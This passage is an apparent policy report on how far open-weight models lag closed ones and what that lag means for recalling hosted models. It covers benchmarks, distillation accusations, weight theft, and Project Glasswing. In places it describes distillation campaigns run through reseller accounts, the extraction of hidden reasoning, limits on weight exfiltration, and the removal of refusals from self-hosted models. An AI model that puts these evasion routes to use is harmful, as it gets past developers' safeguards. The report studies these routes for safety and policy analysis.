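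Open models are now roughly four to six months behind on public tests and roughly eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose questions developers can't easily see. These estimates come from a comparison of 17 benchmarks that mostly uses data Epoch collected. It measures lags in the same way as the example of o1-preview and R1, at thresholds usually set every five percentage points on each test, which gives about 110 lags in total.

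AISI measures only hacking skills, in two ways. One is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for a data analyst with no security background to problems for people with over ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

AISI's other test uses simulated company networks, which a model must attack from start to finish. One takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also about seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI estimates that open models lag by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten months for those released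 between January and September 2025. It gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks and can't tell whether models stall because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

Epoch AI has since built a cyber version of its index. According to its *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was the best open-weight model on the cyber index in October 2026, and it matched the top score among closed models from six to seven months earlier. The table also includes results from CAISI, which placed GLM-5.2 level with closed models from December 2025 in general ability and from February 2026 in cyber.

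| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, since January 2023 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, since January 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 |
| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 |
| AISI, open models of 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 |
| AISI, open models of 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 |
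| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

Estimates differ on whether open models are catching up. AISI found a narrower gap in 2026 than in 2025. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. Both findings could be right, because AISI's recent figure covers two open models and one field.

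In the invented misuse example, with D at 1 month, s at 0.9 and a horizon of 24 months, a recall averts 5 of the 24 units of harm if the lag is four months, 7.7 if it is seven months, and 10.4 if it is ten months. A recall will therefore seem about twice as valuable to someone who relies on the private tests as to someone who relies on Epoch's general index.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how far GLM-5.2 lags behind closed models vary with the comparison used. Z.ai placed its coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which implies a lag of two months or less. CAISI's general comparison implies six months, and AISI's tests on simulated networks imply nearly seven.

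Contamination explains part of the spread. A model that has trained on a test's questions, or similar ones, scores higher than its ability warrants. CAISI wrote a private test in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 36 points on that test (78 per cent to 42), but by only six on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public test of software repair (81 to 75).

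The tests also differ in difficulty and content, so contamination may not explain all of this. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on its private test than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named. Z.ai's claim about standard coding benchmarks may well be accurate, but for the developer of a hosted model, the private test is a better guide to when users could get the same work done elsewhere.

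Private tests have their own faults, some of which make the gap look too large. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and developers of closed models may have seen ARC-AGI puzzles when testers sent them through their APIs. If this helped closed models reach a score early, the measured lag is longer than the real one. Closed models also tend to be tested more often, which gives them more chances of a lucky high score.

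The choice of task matters at least as much. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day it took first place from Claude Fable 5, then five weeks old, on a popular leaderboard for building the visible parts of websites. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known software weaknesses. Fable 5 had come out two months earlier, but on Epoch's cyber index GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier.

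Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, and it also published the CyberGym score itself, so some scepticism is in order. But a developer that wants to match one dangerous skill can concentrate on that skill. Someone who needs only that skill may have a replacement long before open models catch up in general. Someone who needs a model to carry out a long attack alone will have to wait longer. The right lag for a recall is the one measured on the tasks that cause the harm, and for most harms nobody has measured it. (Open models also trail by about seven months at reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, for what that's worth.)

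Hosting quality also affects open models' scores. People who run private tests often avoid the developer's own service so that their questions don't leak to the developer. They instead use another company that promises to delete the data. Small faults in that company's set-up can lower the model's scores without testers noticing, which makes the lag look longer than it is.

CAISI avoided the problem by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on its own servers. It checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores, but the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower until CAISI used a prompt format that Z.ai supplied. AISI made no special effort to maximise open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimates them.

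Epoch adds that leading companies don't always release their best models, which makes the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. This matters for judging who leads in research, but less for recall, because L starts at a model's release and a model that no customer can use doesn't need recalling.

### What an equivalent score leaves out

All these estimates compare ability, but a replacement with equal ability isn't always equally useful. CAISI measured the closed models' abilities without the classifiers and other outer safeguards that ordinary customers face, whereas an attacker usually gets the guarded version. In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building working exploits. Users who run it themselves can remove its refusals entirely. A weaker open model may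 therefore be more useful to someone whose requests a hosted model would block, in which case L overstates the wait.

Hardware requirements can lengthen the delay. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), far too many for an ordinary computer. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. A person who wants to work at home without leaving traces may therefore wait several months longer than a company or criminal group that can rent servers.

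Price is unlikely to delay a switch to an open model, since a user who has lost access to a hosted model will often pay less for the replacement. AISI calculated from advertised prices that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, which are both open models. The open models did not always get as far for the money, and other providers may charge different amounts.

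### Earlier replications

Other developers have been matching withheld models since at least 2019. In February of that year, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version in August, and OpenAI released the original in November.

An open-weight model the size of GPT-3 took longer to appear. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and offered it through an API. Meta published OPT-175B, which is the same size, in May 2022. Epoch's records include dates for both models but no index score for either, so the two-year lag is only in size, and the lag in ability may have been different.

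Epoch counts a lag of about 14 months between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and DeepSeek-V2. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 on the index against GPT-4's 126, a difference that is not statistically significant. Two months later, Epoch rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was a month old. That tie lasted until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

The lag has therefore not shrunk steadily. It was short for GPT-2 and long for GPT-3, which was more expensive to copy. It fell to almost nothing in the summer of 2024 because Meta trained a model with a great deal of computing power and then gave it away. Distillation may also have shortened some of the recent lags.

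### Rivals that are also hosted

A user who loses access to one closed model may already be able to buy an equally good one from another company, without waiting for an open model to catch up. When GPT-5.5 was released in April 2026, it scored 158.2 on Epoch's index, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 had 156.2, both within the uncertainty around GPT-5.5's score. The best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the frontier in the first five months of 2026.

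By Epoch's count, the lead also changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. Some of these leads were very small. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 in November 2025, and 23 days later GPT-5.2 passed Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points on the index, where the uncertainty range around each score was about ten points wide. Gemini 3.1 Pro put Google ahead of OpenAI's models again in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro passed it two weeks later. Customers would hardly have noticed some of these changes, which is also why switching is easy.

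A rival's hosted model is outside the first developer's control, so it counts towards L as defined. For general ability, this brings L close to zero. But the rival can also recall its model and monitor its users, which makes the model a worse fallback for an attacker than an open one. It makes the first developer's recall ineffective only if the rival keeps selling access and lets the same users do the same things with it.

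Whether the owner of an equivalent model also withdraws it depends on the reason for the recall. If all leading models share the fault, a regulator may order every company to act, or rivals may withdraw their models for fear of the same liability. If the fault seems confined to one company, its competitors have an incentive to keep selling and take its customers. In the Fable 5 case, the government's order covered only Anthropic's two models, and comparable products from other companies stayed on sale throughout.

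The lag to open weights is therefore the most time that closed developers can gain by acting together, and a developer acting alone may gain far less. In the invented misuse example, if an equally good rival is on sale from the first day and users can switch to it freely, the recall averts only 2.3 units of harm. If the rivals also withdraw their models and the open lag is seven months, the harm averted rises to 7.7 units. On these numbers, getting competitors to join averts another 5.4 units, more than twice what one developer's recall averts alone.

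### How release decisions change the lag

A capable model becomes open only if someone publishes its weights, and companies that have done so before sometimes choose not to. Meta, whose Llama models had once closed the gap with hosted models, offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a hosted model. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but has kept others, such as Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, on its own servers.

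A company that plans to release a model's weights can first offer the model only as a service. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available as a service on 16 July but had said it would not release the weights until the end of the month. Until then, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model like any other host. If L is measured to the launch of the service, it is about two weeks too short for anyone who needs the weights.

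Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3, delaying the weights for safety reasons. Axios reported that when the company announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. That schedule put their release at around 28 August, and by mid-October Epoch was listing GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model.

Half a month adds little to a six-month lag. In the misuse example, it accounts for 0.45 units of harm averted out of 24. But Z.ai added it with a single decision, without any change in what it knew how to build. A three-month delay would have increased the lag by half.

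Governments can influence these decisions too. The Wire China reports that on 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3's release, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source, and also warned about AI. The Wire China suggests that open weights have suited Beijing so far but that limits may now be necessary. Since Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, such limits could lengthen L for every hosted model.

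DeepSeek went further than a single delay in December 2026, when it published a policy that ties the release of weights to how near a model is to the frontier. The Chinese technology site ITHome describes its three tiers:

| Tier | Ability compared with other models | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against safety red lines, strict mitigation, explicit approval and tests without guardrails; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
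| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek shows and records internally a sufficient margin of safety below its red lines |

(These labels are unrelated to the replacement lag L.) TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that DeepSeek assigns a separate tier for each kind of risk, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Separate tiers are sensible because a model can be far behind the frontier in general but close to it in hacking.

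The policy would make a lag close to zero less likely, because its strictest rule applies when a DeepSeek model has caught up with the best closed models. It would do little about the longer lags that researchers have measured. An open-weight model that trails the frontier by six months, as GLM-5.3 does on Epoch's cyber index, would fall into one of the lower two tiers, where DeepSeek can still publish models after the required checks.

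Both boundaries also move. When another company publishes a stronger open-weight model, more of DeepSeek's models fall into the lowest tier. When a closed company advances the frontier, a DeepSeek model can drop out of the top tier even though it is no less dangerous. If DeepSeek then reclassified the model, it could publish the weights under the easier conditions. The tiers would have delayed the release only until the frontier moved, which at the recent pace might take weeks.

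DeepSeek's policy covers only its own future releases. Z.ai, Moonshot or Alibaba could still publish a frontier model while DeepSeek held one back, and DeepSeek can't recall the weights of R1 or V4-Pro. DeepSeek judges whether the margin of safety is sufficient, and it can rewrite the policy. A developer that hosts its models and counts on this policy for extra months would be relying on one competitor's promise, but the lag depends on whichever competitor publishes an equivalent model first.

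## How copies leave custody through distillation and theft

The replacement lag L also depends on how much rivals can take from the hosted model. They can train on its answers, which requires only a customer's access, or steal its weights. Training on answers produces a weaker copy but is much easier than theft. Hosts have counted millions of exchanges in attempts at this kind of training.

### How distillation works

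To distil a hosted model, a developer starts by writing prompts that exercise the skill it wants to copy, such as repairing software. It sends them to the model and stores the replies. It may also collect the model's reasoning or its rankings of competing answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* lists both as useful training material.

In the next step, called supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains its own model, the student, to predict the stored replies of the hosted model, the teacher, one word fragment at a time. This can be very cheap for a small model. In March 2023, a Stanford team spent less than $600 to collect 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and train Meta's smallest LLaMA model on them.

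Most developers now add reinforcement learning, in which the student model attempts tasks that a program can check and training reinforces the approaches that worked. A teacher model can write the tasks or grade the attempts, but the student has to generate the attempts itself.

Distillation once meant a more powerful technique, in which the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next word, not just from the words it produced. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders can't do this because APIs don't reveal the necessary information. Developers can do it with their own models, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes the technique as widespread in the training of that year's leading models.

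Some abilities survive the process better than others. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models using about 800,000 examples, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores. A student with 7 billion parameters kept 95 per cent of R1's score on MATH, a set of competition problems. It kept only about 70 per cent on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, and on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. A student with 1.5 billion parameters kept barely a third of the AIME score. (The students owed part of these scores to their own earlier training.)

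Distillation also transfers broad factual knowledge poorly. Epoch points to OpenAI's "mini" models, which do worse than the larger models on tasks that require a lot of recall. It thinks a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher is unlikely to keep the same broad set of abilities. Distillation is therefore more useful to a developer that wants one skill than to a developer that wants a model as generally capable as the original.

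The safeguards may not carry over at all. Some are classifiers that run outside the model, so a student model never learns from them, and the new developer may not build its own.

### Why selling access opens the leak

Distillers train their own models on the answers a host sells. The host can't cut them off without identifying them, and a single request rarely gives them away. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any office worker might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

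Filters against dangerous requests don't solve the problem, because the distiller doesn't have to ask for anything dangerous. OpenAI sells help with programming and defensive security work, and worries that a student model trained on many of these harmless answers may learn skills that are also useful to an attacker.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell in China.

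| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies on political subjects |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming and tool use |

The companies reached Claude through services that resell access and spread the traffic over many accounts. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses and details attached to the requests. Some of those details, it says, matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If that is right, a distiller can start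 copying a model about a day after its release.

None of the three labs had publicly answered the accusation when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In April, AI policy researcher Helen Toner cited reports on distillation from OpenAI and Google, as well as Anthropic, in her testimony to a Senate committee (Toner, 2026).

The dispute sharpened after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a week, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation.

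In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly passing its customers' questions to Claude and returning the answers as Kimi's, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 such requests through 5,380 accounts in one instance, and it believes Moonshot trained on the replies. Moonshot declined to comment. China's Commerce Ministry had already said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis".

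In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI complained of attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which customers don't normally see. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, there were 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users, mostly over two days in July. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but did not say how many of the requests succeeded.

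The largest claim comes from three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese developers and calls distillation the "critical core" of their work. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the amount of data the companies took does not show how much their models improved.

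The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, months before either of those models existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't say so. This is a reason not to rely on the list when judging how much any particular model gained from distillation, though it doesn't clear DeepSeek.

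### Whether Fable 5 taught Kimi K3

K3 did show signs of having learned from Claude. It sometimes introduced itself as Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research found this in a significant share of its answers, according to the Russian news site The Insider. A model can pick up such habits from Claude's replies on public web pages, so the finding doesn't prove that Moonshot collected data from Anthropic. It also doesn't show which Claude model was the source.

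Fable 5 is unlikely to have been the main source for K3's distillation, because its suspension in June left ordinary customers only about eighteen days to use it before K3 appeared. Lambert concludes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher, although its answers could help later models.

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers also rejected the accusation for lack of evidence, and that some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations. In a post described in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape" but acknowledged that K3 appears to be a very good model. That concession is notable from a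 competitor, but it is weak evidence about K3's origins, since a partly distilled model can be very good.

In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls K3 "somewhat distilled" and thinks its benchmark scores make it look more capable than it is. This middle position fits the evidence best. Moonshot could have collected a good deal of Fable 5 data, as the agencies allege, and still have gained little from it by 16 July.

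### How much of the short lag distillation explains

Anthropic says that the rapid progress of the Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. Epoch AI partly agrees. It considers how poorer competitors keep up with leading companies that have roughly ten times their computing power. Inventing better methods doesn't favour the competitors, since the richer companies have at least as much talent and can run more experiments. Copying published or leaked ideas helps, but the leading companies can do that too. Although it calls the evidence patchy, Epoch finds distillation the most convincing explanation, and guesses that it narrows the gap severalfold without closing it.

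Lambert thinks the effect is shrinking. Distillation mostly seeds a student's behavior early in training, especially in an unfamiliar field, before a long period of reinforcement learning. As developers put more work into that period, the early examples account for less of the final result. The strongest model also isn't always the best teacher. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that the large gains come from reinforcement learning. He works at Zyphra, a developer that distils other models, so he has experience with the technique and a reason to defend it.

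Beren adds that a developer without a teacher model could pay human experts to write the examples. He argues that China has plenty of experts, but that they are slow and expensive. On this view, distillation mainly saves money rather than providing abilities a developer couldn't otherwise get, and blocking it would delay a well-funded competitor only for as long as it takes to hire people.

The volumes in Anthropic's account fit both views. Lambert puts a typical set of fine-tuning prompts at around a million. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would supply a small part of such a set, while MiniMax's 13 million would fill it many times over. The comparison is rough because an exchange may be one step of a longer task. Distillation may therefore have been a small experiment at DeepSeek and a major source of training data at MiniMax.

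Developers also catch up without distillation, partly because knowing that something works saves them much of the search for a method. According to Epoch, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, using limited public information. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but several companies had their own reasoning models within months.

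The benefit of distillation can be roughly converted into months. Suppose the leading companies' effective computing power, meaning hardware and better methods together, grows tenfold a year, and distillation makes a follower's computing power go three times as far. The follower then gains log 3 ÷ log 10, or 0.48, of a year, which is nearly six months. If distillation makes it go only one and a half times as far, the gain is about two months. These inputs are invented, though "three times" loosely resembles Epoch's "several".

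Epoch AI puts the recent lag at four months on its general index. In the invented misuse example, a recall with that lag averts 5 of the 24 units of harm. Without distillation, the lag would be six to ten months on these assumptions, and the recall would avert 7 to 10 units. Distillation could therefore reduce the harm averted by between just under a third and a half, which is a wide range to base a policy on.

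A developer could narrow the uncertainty about how much distillation helps by training several student models from the same starting model, some on a teacher's answers and some on examples from humans or open-weight models. The developer would then give them all the same reinforcement learning, compare them on private tests, and record the time and cost of each. Nobody has published such a comparison for a model near the frontier.

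OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which two student models learned programming and defensive security tasks from the same teacher model. One student saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw what a customer sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After fine-tuning, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it did better only when it could use the most computing power OpenAI tested, and with less, the other student did better. This supports Lambert's view that later training dilutes the advantage. But both students had a teacher, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done without one.

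Records from MiniMax or Moonshot would help more, but neither company has a reason to publish them. If hosts closed an access route and open models then fell further behind only on the skills that distillers had targeted, that would also suggest distillation had been helping them keep up.

### The countermeasures and what they cost

Hosts can check who their customers are. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because distillers most often used these to set up fraudulent accounts. Students, outside safety researchers and small companies also need these accounts. Toner told the senators that companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to access.

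AI companies have to keep banning accounts. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those it lost. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. At that volume, even a very accurate detector will lock out some honest customers. Since April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also shared information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to a research centre at Fudan University, which cites Bloomberg.

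Hiding the reasoning protects the most valuable training data. In OpenAI's own automated tests, attempts to recover a model's reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. A real attacker may find a method the tests didn't cover. The student experiment also suggests that a distiller can learn a lot from the visible answers without seeing the hidden reasoning.

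This protection also burdens honest developers. ITHome explains that if they edit an earlier message in a conversation, the API discards the reasoning that followed from it. Outside researchers lose more, since they can't read the steps the model took to reach an answer and must rely on the model developer's summary.

The host can also answer suspicious requests with a weaker model. IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle* reports that OpenAI does this with suspicious hacking requests. Doing the same to a distiller would give them poorer training data. The drawback is that defenders also get worse help when their legitimate work looks like an attack.

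More troublingly, the agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. If the host suspects an honest customer by mistake, that customer would get worse answers without knowing it. A safety researcher who sends thousands of similar prompts, as evaluations require, looks rather like a distiller and might publish findings about a degraded model. A visible refusal is less likely to mislead either of them.

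Restricted release works best against distillation, because nobody can distil answers they can't obtain. Epoch notes that leading companies could keep their strongest models for themselves or selected customers. This would lengthen L, but it would also keep those models from almost everyone who could benefit from them.

All of these measures protect revenue as well as safety. A distiller can sell a model with similar abilities for less, and Anthropic is preparing to go public. It is therefore hard to tell a company's motives from the measures alone.

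### Stolen and leaked weights

A thief who obtains a model's weights doesn't need to train a student model. The copy has all the original's abilities, and neither a ban nor a recall affects it.

In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. The best-known leak came about a week later, when somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Copies kept spreading despite Meta's requests to remove them. In January 2024 an employee of a customer with early access leaked a model from the French company Mistral. In both cases the developer had given the file to somebody outside the company, so these leaks are better evidence about the risks of sharing models than about the security of a developer's own servers.

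*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur and colleagues, lists 38 ways to attack the servers that hold a model's weights. It proposes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who look for easy targets |
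| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

They judged that no developer could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard for Claude Opus 4, aimed at criminals, corporate spies and most other non-state attackers. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that target the company with sophisticated methods. In February 2026 Anthropic cited RAND's assessment of level 5 when it explained why a single company would struggle to meet the strictest safeguards alone. The argument for hosting therefore assumes that developers can keep their models from a determined state, which Anthropic, one of its main advocates, doesn't claim it can do.

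Selling access makes the weights harder to guard. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping few copies and limiting who can reach them, but a popular model has to run on many machines. Claude also runs on Amazon's infrastructure, so its security depends on Amazon's staff and systems as well as Anthropic's.

Limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights makes large models slower to steal, and Anthropic sets such a limit. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, takes up about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per parameter. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 16 days to copy it out, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit does less to stop an insider who can carry the weights out on a disk.

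Theft and distillation weaken recall in different ways. Theft cuts the lag L to zero for the thief, or below zero if it happens before release, but doesn't change it for other users if the thief keeps the copy secret. In the misuse example with a five-month lag, if a secret thief accounts for 5 per cent of the harm, the recall averts 5.6 units instead of 5.9. If distillation instead helps someone publish an equivalent model two months sooner, the lag falls to three months for everyone and the recall averts only 4.1 units.

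These figures understate the harm from theft if the thief is a state that can do far more damage than ordinary users. The outcome is also much worse if the thief publishes the weights, as happened with LLaMA. Everyone then has a perfect replacement at once, so the recall averts at most 2.3 units.

However, a stolen model becomes outdated. The thief has one version and must break in again to get the next, while a distiller can start copying each new model as soon as it goes on sale.

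## Whether the delay helps defenders against misuse

Misuse is the hardest case for recall because the people doing the harm want to go on doing it. Someone who has grown too attached to a chatbot may stop when the developer withdraws it, but a ransomware gang will look for another model, whether it comes from an honest rival, a distiller or a thief. Less than two weeks after GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get the model to help them, according to a security consultant cited in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). This suggests that criminals follow new models closely, though it isn't evidence of attacks.

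The substitution share s is therefore close to 1 once an equivalent exists, and a recall helps mostly in the months before that. During those months, defenders can also prepare for the new capability before everyone has it, and the host can watch for people who abuse it.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that AI may make it much easier to hack infrastructure or build biological weapons, and that society can't yet reliably stop such attacks. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed such a strategy, which combines tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

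She objects that the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, even though each year's best model costs more to train than the last. She says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Helping a novice engineer smallpox takes a fixed level of ability, so a government that wanted to keep that ability from everyone would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers.

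Toner would instead treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. The buffer starts when somebody can clearly forecast the capability, which may be before any model with it goes on sale, so it can be longer than the replacement lag L. Governments and companies can lengthen it by delaying wide availability or forecasting earlier. Toner supports modest delays, including the usual practice of keeping frontier models private until open equivalents appear.

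She limits the argument to misuse. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less hopeful that adaptation would help against a loss of control. Even for misuse, she warns that several threats could arrive at once, or that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

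A buffer of length L reduces defenders' exposure even if it is shorter than the adaptation time A, though it must outlast A to prevent exposure altogether. If A is 12 months and L is 5, defenders are exposed for seven months instead of twelve. It matters more that defenders start work when the buffer starts. If they wait until an open model appears, they are exposed for the full twelve months, just as they would be without the delay.

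### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

The best test of this argument so far is in cybersecurity. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* independently confirmed that the model was more capable than earlier ones, especially in simulated multi-step attacks.

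Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that around 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities after a month. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published more about its results than most. Its *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview, while Firefox 148 fixed 22 found in an earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

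Mozilla thinks AI that finds security flaws could permanently favour defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months of expert work finding it, while a defender can't search a whole browser that thoroughly by hand. If AI can find every flaw a human expert could, with little work, the defender can find them first and an attacker gains less from a long search.

Volunteers often maintain open-source software, and fixing the flaws in it took much longer than finding them. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities as serious. By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

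Anthropic says the number is low because many reports were recent, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also complains that almost nobody had patched the flaws and that Anthropic withheld the details. AISI's tests are evidence against his view of the model, although they measured attacks more than the search for flaws. His complaint about patching was fair in May. Withholding the details of unpatched flaws is normal practice, but it means outsiders have to take much of the tally on trust.

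Anthropic's own figures also make exclusive access look less important. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to report each flaw to a volunteer and wait. For them, the authority and staff to make changes mattered more than access to the strongest model. When Anthropic later expanded Glasswing, it said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and deploying the fixes.

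### How patches reach users

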